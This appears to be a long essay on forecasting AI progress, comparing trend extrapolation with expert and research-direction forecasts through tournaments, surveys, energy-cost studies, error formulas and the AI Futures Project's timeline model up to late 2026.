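Several organisations have scored whole forecasts, not just judgments of ideas. Most of the AI studies compare groups of people, such as specialists and skilled generalists, but members of every group may combine trends with arguments about particular methods. To compare forecasts based on trends with those based on research directions, a study has to sort forecasts by how they were made, and the best studies that do this are about other technologies.

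### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters (generalists with excellent records at predicting world events) and 89 were experts on subjects related to catastrophic risk. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and tried to persuade each other.

One question was directly about algorithmic progress. Participants forecast how much more efficient training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, would be by the end of 2024 and of 2030 than it was for AlexNet. They knew Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 44-fold gain in seven years, and one team calculated that the same pace would give a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030.

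Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the institute, converted them into yearly rates for 2024 to 2030. The superforecasters' range was about 1.2× to 1.6× a year and the experts' was 1.4× to 1.7×. Both ranges were below the historical rate that OpenAI had measured, which was slightly above 1.7×.

Some forecasters who predicted slower progress than the trend implied wrote that such fast growth usually reverts to the mean. Others pointed out that algorithms improve in irregular jumps, that OpenAI's table had few entries, and that nobody had submitted new results to its leaderboard. One team thought stagnation "may be just as plausible as further exponential growth". Those who argued for faster progress mostly extrapolated the past trend, and none of the arguments that Hadshar quotes mentions a new training method. The forecasters therefore disagreed about how far to trust the trend, and the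 question didn't test forecasting from untapped research directions.

ImageNet efficiency is hard to score now that the field has moved on from ImageNet, but later estimates of efficiency gains in language models are mostly 3× a year or more. Hadshar also put the tournament's figures for algorithms and spending into an Epoch AI model of when AI will transform the economy. The median date moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' figures and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Slower growth in spending caused most of the delay, and slower algorithmic progress was the next largest cause. Epoch AI had an advantage because its figures drew on research that appeared after the tournament closed.

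By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
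| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Four related questions are a small sample, but both groups clearly expected much slower progress than occurred.

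The experts' lead may partly reflect optimism about their own fields. Domain experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

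The tournament included one test of method, in which the institute compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to using trends, but the 38 questions covered many subjects, and several concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suit simple rules. The result doesn't show that a straight line would have predicted the AI scores in the table.

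### When would AI solve a famous open problem?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, kept the invitation vague so that opinions about AI risk would not affect who replied, and heard back from 15 percent. The survey was careful compared with others of its kind, and the respondents knew the field well.

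One survey question was when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported the 2023 answer as 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, roughly four years later, even though o1-preview had come out in the meantime.

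Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years. AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, it came within two years of the forecast, about 28 years earlier than the median prediction.

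Knowing how AI works evidently did not make these researchers reliable at predicting dates. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These answers are 69 years apart, although the two questions describe similar abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 estimate had been 2060 only a year earlier.

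The survey compares researchers' opinions with events but does not test them against a trend. There was no measure of partial progress on the Millennium problems to extrapolate. A forecaster could have extrapolated scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with known answers, but would still have had to judge what those scores implied about unsolved problems. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on a forecasting panel, followed the scores and gave a Millennium solution only a 7 percent chance by December 2027. He had not expected the scores to rise so fast, and thought new insight might be much harder for AI than difficult exercises.

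At least one person expected progress too early. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast failed, but it seems to have been off by only months, compared with decades for the survey.

### The LEAP panel against results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a more regular exercise, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Each month the panel (LEAP) collects numerical forecasts from AI scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would at least help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This was far more optimistic than the survey median, though the LEAP question was easier to satisfy.

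| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming tasks | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | By the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
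| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, appears to show five years of expected progress arriving in weeks. A reader's comment on the article points out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers. The direction of the forecasting error is clear, but a few lucky solutions could change its size considerably.

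Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still more than three years too slow. He concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

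A smaller comparison covers effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave a median of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Both groups thought improvements after pretraining were the most likely source of a speed-up. Assuming that AI already beat people at month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so the groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would be able to do such research. Nobody can score the answers yet, and with so few people, one or two different answers would move the medians.

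### Would the faster trend have done better?

Todd identifies two errors that he made and thinks others shared. In early 2025, forecasters could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but didn't know whether the faster rate would continue or progress would return to the older one. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress then continued at the faster rate.

The other error was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. A forecaster may see a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small gain of two points, and so expect a score of 10 percent to reach 12 next. Todd argues that doubling is the better guide at low scores, so the comparable step is from 10 to 20 percent.

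The task-length forecasts fit his account of the first error. The longest task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. To reach only 3.4 hours by the end of December, the length would have to double about every seven months, roughly the rate METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. Todd forecast 6 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months, close to the pace since 2024. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Extending the faster trend would have been better here, and also for FrontierMath and revenue.

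In early 2025, though, forecasters could not tell from the data alone which trend to extend. The faster one had lasted less than a year, and Ho and colleagues' method often detects accelerations that did not happen. A forecaster needed another reason to prefer the faster trend, such as a belief that reasoning training would keep producing large gains. That belief is an inside view about a particular method, so the success of the faster trend is partly a success for direction forecasting.

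In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared Brier scores on a set of forecasting questions. The best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and the models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line suggested that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they had probably done so by July 2026, a few months earlier than projected but well within the interval.

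People can also do well over a single year. A survey by AI Digest, a newsletter on AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
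| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were very good for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents saw o3's much better scores before answering, which made forecasting easier. The forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate. Epoch AI infers from respondents' reasons that some failed to extend the existing trend and relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030, but those who expected this later were about equally accurate in forecasting the benchmarks a year ahead.

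The public predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected are mostly overestimates of AI progress, probably because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it. Two of them are direction forecasts. In October 2024, Jack Gallagher bet that within a year most developers would stop using Adam, the standard optimizer. Taylor judges this partly correct, since the optimizer Muon had become popular and several leading Chinese models used it. Another forecaster wrongly predicted that within six months, a method for learning continuously during use would give a small model the abilities of GPT-4 and almost unlimited memory. We can't estimate a success rate from two hand-picked cases, and the large AI surveys contain hardly any questions of this kind.

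### Experts and models in other technologies

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared old forecasts about many technologies with what had happened, and tested whether nine features predicted accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

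With methods based on expert opinion, a larger share of the predicted events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, unlike recent forecasts of AI benchmarks.

This supports a division of labour between the two approaches, but the forecasts did not all concern the same events. Extending a trend requires a quantity with good historical data, and such quantities may be easier to predict. Experts may also have named safer events. Some of the difference in the methods' results could therefore come from differences in what they were used to forecast.

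Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They took six energy technologies whose future costs experts had earlier forecast, and used simple models to forecast the same costs from past data. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

Each model used one of two regularities. Under Moore's law in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so a forecast also needs an estimate of future production. For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, a tenfold increase in cumulative production (about 3.3 doublings) cuts it by roughly half, since 0.8^3.3 is about 0.48.

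Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, but nearly all the forecasts from both models and experts underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past trends nor the experts had fully captured.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct test, because experts and models predicted the same quantity for the same year. The trend models were more accurate, but the task favored them. Costs change fairly smoothly and have long records, and the experts had to estimate a number instead of picking the invention that would lower it. The result is a good reason to prefer a fitted trend to an expert's guess about next year's compute efficiency, but it is much weaker evidence about whether experts could have picked out looped transformers.

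### How the error of a trend forecast grows

A trend forecast should come with an error range. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) derives one and checks it against the past costs of 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster estimates the average from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The typical error is then:

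error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from a small error in estimating the average rate from past data, whose effect grows in proportion to the distance of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested the idea by forecasting from many past dates as if they didn't know what came later. In their fuller version, part of each year's shock carries over into the next, which makes the forecast errors larger.

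Suppose the yearly gain in compute efficiency behaves in this way, with K = 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale, so that a typical shock changes the year's gain by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. With ten years of data, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Typical error on the logarithmic scale | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 0.99 | 2.7× |
| 10 | 2.24 | 9.4× |

At 3× a year, efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold in ten years, but an actual rise of 6,300× or 550,000× would be an ordinary forecasting error. That range is still fairly narrow compared with the one produced by compounding current estimates of the yearly rate over ten years.

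Data since 2024, when the trend has been faster, may describe the present better, but using only those data leaves the rate much less certain. By the same formula, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error of 3.9× with ten years of data and 8.1× with two. The formula assumes that the average rate stays the same. If the rate changes, as it may have for the capability trend in 2024, the true error will be larger than the calculated one.

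### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record of forecasts about named advances. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when each of several hundred scientific and technical advances will be realised. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy now runs the surveys. They use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. The results are direction forecasts because each one gives a date for a named advance.

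Reviewers went back to the 1971 survey about twenty years later and judged that roughly two-thirds of the advances had come about at least in part, but only a little over a quarter fully. The two-thirds figure therefore depends on how generously reviewers treat partial success. Deciding whether Astra's looping counts as neuralese involves the same difficulty.

Neither figure measures whether the experts got the dates right. If they expected an advance in 1980 and it arrived in 1990, a review in 1991 would still count it as realised. An expert panel can have a good record of choosing feasible advances but a poor one of predicting when they will arrive, which is the pattern Fye and colleagues found across methods.

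The surveys also can't be compared with trend forecasts, because nobody made any for the same list of advances. The committees that wrote the questions had already selected advances that seemed plausible and important. A success rate of two-thirds shows that such committees can choose sensible goals, but not that their judgment beats a simple base rate or that they can choose between competing methods for reaching a goal.

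If advances arrived at a constant rate, a 65 percent chance within twenty years would mean only about a 15 percent chance within three (1 − 0.35^(3/20)). That rate comes from the technology of the 1970s and 1980s, and as a base rate for AI it would be too low if AI itself is speeding up the research.

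## How can the two approaches be combined?

The usual advice is to start from a base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case. This advice comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project studied why some forecasters are more accurate than others. The third of the *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, from his book with Dan Gardner, is to balance the outside and inside views. Even when an event looks unique, a forecaster should ask how often similar events happen.

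The size of the adjustment depends on how well the evidence separates successes from failures. Suppose one in ten early-stage ideas eventually works, and a new idea has passed a small experiment. If 60 percent of the ideas that eventually work pass such a test, and 20 percent of the others do, passing triples the odds of success from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the experiment would probably have given a much higher estimate.

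Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* reports that experiments have shown these habits to improve accuracy. But Good Judgment sells training in them, and the research was mostly about world politics. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. Starting from a base rate helps little if the rate comes from a period of slower progress.

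### When the breakthrough is already in the trend

A measured trend already includes the breakthroughs of its period, so a forecaster who adds the next breakthrough on top may count it twice.

Suppose compute efficiency has risen 3× a year for ten years, and a particular untapped research direction has a 30 percent chance of giving a one-time 10× gain within the next three years. Extrapolating the trend alone gives a 27× gain (3^3) over those three years. If the gain from the new direction comes on top of the trend, there is a 70 percent chance of a 27× total gain and a 30 percent chance of 270×.

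Now suppose that two 10× breakthroughs happened during those ten years. The total gain of 3^10, about 59,000×, is then 100× from the breakthroughs multiplied by about 590× from smaller improvements, or 1.9× a year. Extending the trend for three years means assuming 6.8× from smaller improvements and an average of 0.6 breakthroughs, worth 10^0.6, or about 4×. The named direction accounts for 0.3 of those breakthroughs, which leaves 0.3 for ideas the forecaster can't name. The forecast is therefore 6.8 × 10^0.3, or about 13.5×, if the direction fails, and about 135× if it succeeds.

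| How the forecaster treats the direction | It fails (70%) | It succeeds (30%) | Average on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an addition to the trend | 27× | 270× | 54× |
| As part of what sustains the trend | 13.5× | 135× | 27× |

To tell which row applies, the forecaster can ask what she would predict if she learned that the direction had failed. If her forecast would fall below the trend, the direction was helping to sustain that trend.

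Forecasters can add the expected gain from an untapped research direction to a historical trend when the trend leaves out gains of that kind. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covered only pretraining, so Aschenbrenner could reasonably add the gains from reasoning methods to it. Adding them to a capability trend measured since 2024 would be a mistake, because reasoning training probably produced much of that trend.

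Adding to the trend can also be right if large steps are about to become more common. If a list of directions implies 1.5 large steps in three years and the past rate implies 0.6, the forecaster should add only the extra 0.9. Before doing so, the forecaster should check whether a similar list made three years earlier would also have implied 1.5. If so, the current list is probably too optimistic.

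Todd used research directions in the second way in March 2025. He named four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and the software around agents) and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, although the figures he extrapolated from the trend have been too low.

Knowledge of a method can also be a reason to forecast slower progress than the trend suggests. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo attributed the speed-up since 2024 to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. They could not keep up that pace once it took up most of their training compute, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The argument was sensible, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had since improved faster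 than the three had expected.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) proposes a different way to choose between the two approaches. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree. Tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very poorly, have no useful trend to extrapolate, so he would reason from how hard they are for any learning system.

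His examples are forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of current AI. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed that limit. Economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to generate text and images. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities included neither programming nor mathematics.

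Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20 percent of tasks, and automating 23 percent of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. The savings would raise productivity on those tasks by about 17.6 percent, which works out to 0.8 percent across the economy. The 20 percent figure is based on what models could do at the time, so the calculation leaves out any abilities they gain later. If AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, the same method would give 2.4 percent.

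These cases are good evidence against assuming that AI's abilities will stay the same. They are weaker evidence against trend forecasts of compute efficiency, because those forecasts don't cover which tasks AI will learn. A forecaster in 2016 could have predicted the growth in efficiency correctly without knowing that models would write programs.

### Spreading the chance over orders of magnitude

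For tasks that people can do and AI can't, Erdil starts from the brain. He argues that a neural network could match a person at such a task if it had four things:

- about 10^15 FLOP per second while running, a common estimate for the brain
- about 10^24 FLOP of training, which is that rate for the billion seconds a person lives before about 30
- as much training data as a person receives
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must fit well within 100 megabytes because the genome has to encode it

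Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. Evolution found one, and thermodynamic limits imply that it used much less than 10^45 FLOP. Developers had used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025. He has no simple way to narrow down how much more the search needs, so he gives every order of magnitude up to 10^45 the same probability.

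He expects the cumulative total to grow about 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, that covers 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Erdil's calculation from 10^30 FLOP | 3/15 = 20% |
| Starting from 10^26 FLOP | 3/19 = 16% |
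| Computation grows 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold | 2/15 = 13% |
| The search needs at most 10^40 FLOP | 3/10 = 30% |
| Half of the probability lies above 10^40 FLOP | 0.5 × 3/10 = 15% |
| Half of the probability lies below 10^35 FLOP | 0.5 × 3/5 = 30% |

These choices affect the result less than one might expect. A bigger doubt is whether total computation measures the search for new algorithms at all, since most of it goes into training and running models with known methods, which tests few new algorithms. Researchers may also need far less computation than evolution did, because they can learn why an algorithm failed, while evolution could only keep or discard it.

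Assuming certain success by 10^45 FLOP also has the odd effect of making the forecast more optimistic after repeated failure. If the next three orders of magnitude bring no success, the chance of success in the following three rises to 3/12, or 25 percent. Someone less sure that this kind of search can succeed would instead become more doubtful.

Erdil thinks the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than 10 percent, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. He also argued that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than perception and movement, for which evolution has given people very efficient algorithms. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction well. His method gives a probability and a date but doesn't identify a research direction, and it still relies on the trend of growing computing power.

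### How the AI Futures Model handles discoveries

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 combines the approaches in more detail. It first extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate all of a company's coding. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would get there. Better algorithms come from research effort according to this equation:

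growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here S is software efficiency and R is research effort, which depends on coding work, computing power for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, for example, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes a similar equation as a standard model of innovation.

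The model treats future breakthroughs as part of a smooth flow that rises with research effort, rather than listing them individually, which avoids adding them to the trend twice. Kokotajlo considered an alternative in which new paradigms have some chance each year of changing the slope. Suppose growth is 3× a year, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that it rises permanently to 6×. Over three years, there is a 51 percent chance of 27× growth, a 20 percent chance of 216×, and a 29 percent chance of something in between. A change of slope can therefore matter more than a one-time gain, but the measured slope may already include earlier changes of this kind.

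The project's best guess was that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. It cited early forecasts based on the brain's computing power, including Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029. But the record is mixed, since Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and predicted 2010. The forecasters also used their judgment to adjust the model's results. Eli Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data.

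Readers raised several objections:

- **The shape of the trend.** The model usually assumes that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought an ordinary exponential was usually the right choice. Kokotajlo calculated that this would delay his date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if task length kept doubling every four months.
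- **The meaning of the measure.** Another reader argued that an infinite task length tells us how the measure relates to ability, and not how soon the ability will arrive. Lifland replied that a very long task length is direct evidence that a model can automate coding. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the two could be related in many ways.
- **Temporary gains.** A third reader thought that reinforcement learning and longer thinking would soon become too expensive to expand. Lifland accepted that such arguments were valuable but gave more weight to the trend.
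- **Too much detail.** A fourth pointed out that Moore's law had fitted a straight line over time better than a line against investment, so a forecaster in 1990 who modelled the inputs might have done worse. Someone else cited a study of 62 technologies in which accounting for cumulative production worked slightly better than time alone.

The dates depended heavily on how the project built the model. The project's previous model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone. The new model's medians are three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. The writer titotal had severely criticised the earlier model. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts a few mistakes but disputes most of the criticism.

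### The forecasts move to 2027

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measurements led him to think the length of tasks AI can complete was now doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. But he also lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland and colleagues added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew which task length would be enough.

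METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that it implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

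Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7× in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027.

That last result deserves caution because it comes from the small share of simulations in which AI help was unusually powerful, and these naturally continue to move quickly. If the model missed the acceleration because it left out some other cause, those simulations could be misleading. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2× in May, the dates became later.

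Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR had found that training compute explained little of the faster progress, but it had not ruled out experimental compute. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI.

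Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of about 1.3× per researcher and about 1.1× for overall progress.

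The survey compared new models with an older one rather than with no AI, so it probably understates the total benefit. Tadepalli's two figures multiply to about 1.4×, which is below METR's central estimate of 2× but within the range of 1.3× to 3× that METR would not have found surprising. His objections are good reasons to widen the forecast, but they don't rule out a large effect from AI. His point that METR's evidence concerns AI research rather than all expert work is a particularly strong objection to the forecast for virtually all tasks.

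In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks some people have overreacted, and he warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates a lot.

### What automated research changes

A trend measured while people did the research is a poor guide once AI does much of it. If algorithms improved 3× a year before AI helped, and AI makes the research 1.7 times as fast, the new rate is 3^1.7, or about 6.5× a year. Over three years, algorithms would improve about 270× instead of 27×, which is the same increase a guaranteed 10× breakthrough would add. But if a forecaster measured the 3× rate after AI had begun to help, multiplying the pace by 1.7 would count that help twice.

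The speed-up may also grow. Suppose each doubling of efficiency raises research effort in the equation above by a factor of 2^m. If m is greater than β, better AI more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. With β = 0.5, each doubling would take about 7 percent less time than the one before if m were 0.6, and about 7 percent more if m were 0.4. In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, improvements in research taste alone produced accelerating progress in 38 percent of simulations.

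Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which favors acceleration. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing studies rely on flawed data and models, so a forecaster can't yet choose confidently between the two cases.

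Bottlenecks could limit the effect. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the benefit depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the work. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, and people have to do the rest at their usual speed before or after the AI's part, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

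AI researchers can try many ideas at once, which changes forecasts based on untapped research directions. If each direction has an independent 3 percent chance of a breakthrough, trying ten gives a 26 percent chance of at least one, and trying a hundred gives 95 percent. An obstacle shared by all the directions would limit that chance, however many AI tried. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also allows for diminishing returns when more researchers work in parallel.

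A base rate per calendar year therefore becomes misleading, as AI's sudden refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. It would be better to estimate the chance of success per unit of research effort and then forecast the effort. If an idea has a 10 percent chance of success in a year of research at the old pace, and AI completes five such years of research in one, the idea's chance of success within a calendar year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent.

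That calculation assumes that every part of the work speeds up equally. A project might need six months of thinking and programming followed by a six-month training run. If AI makes only the first part five times as fast, the project still takes a little over seven months.
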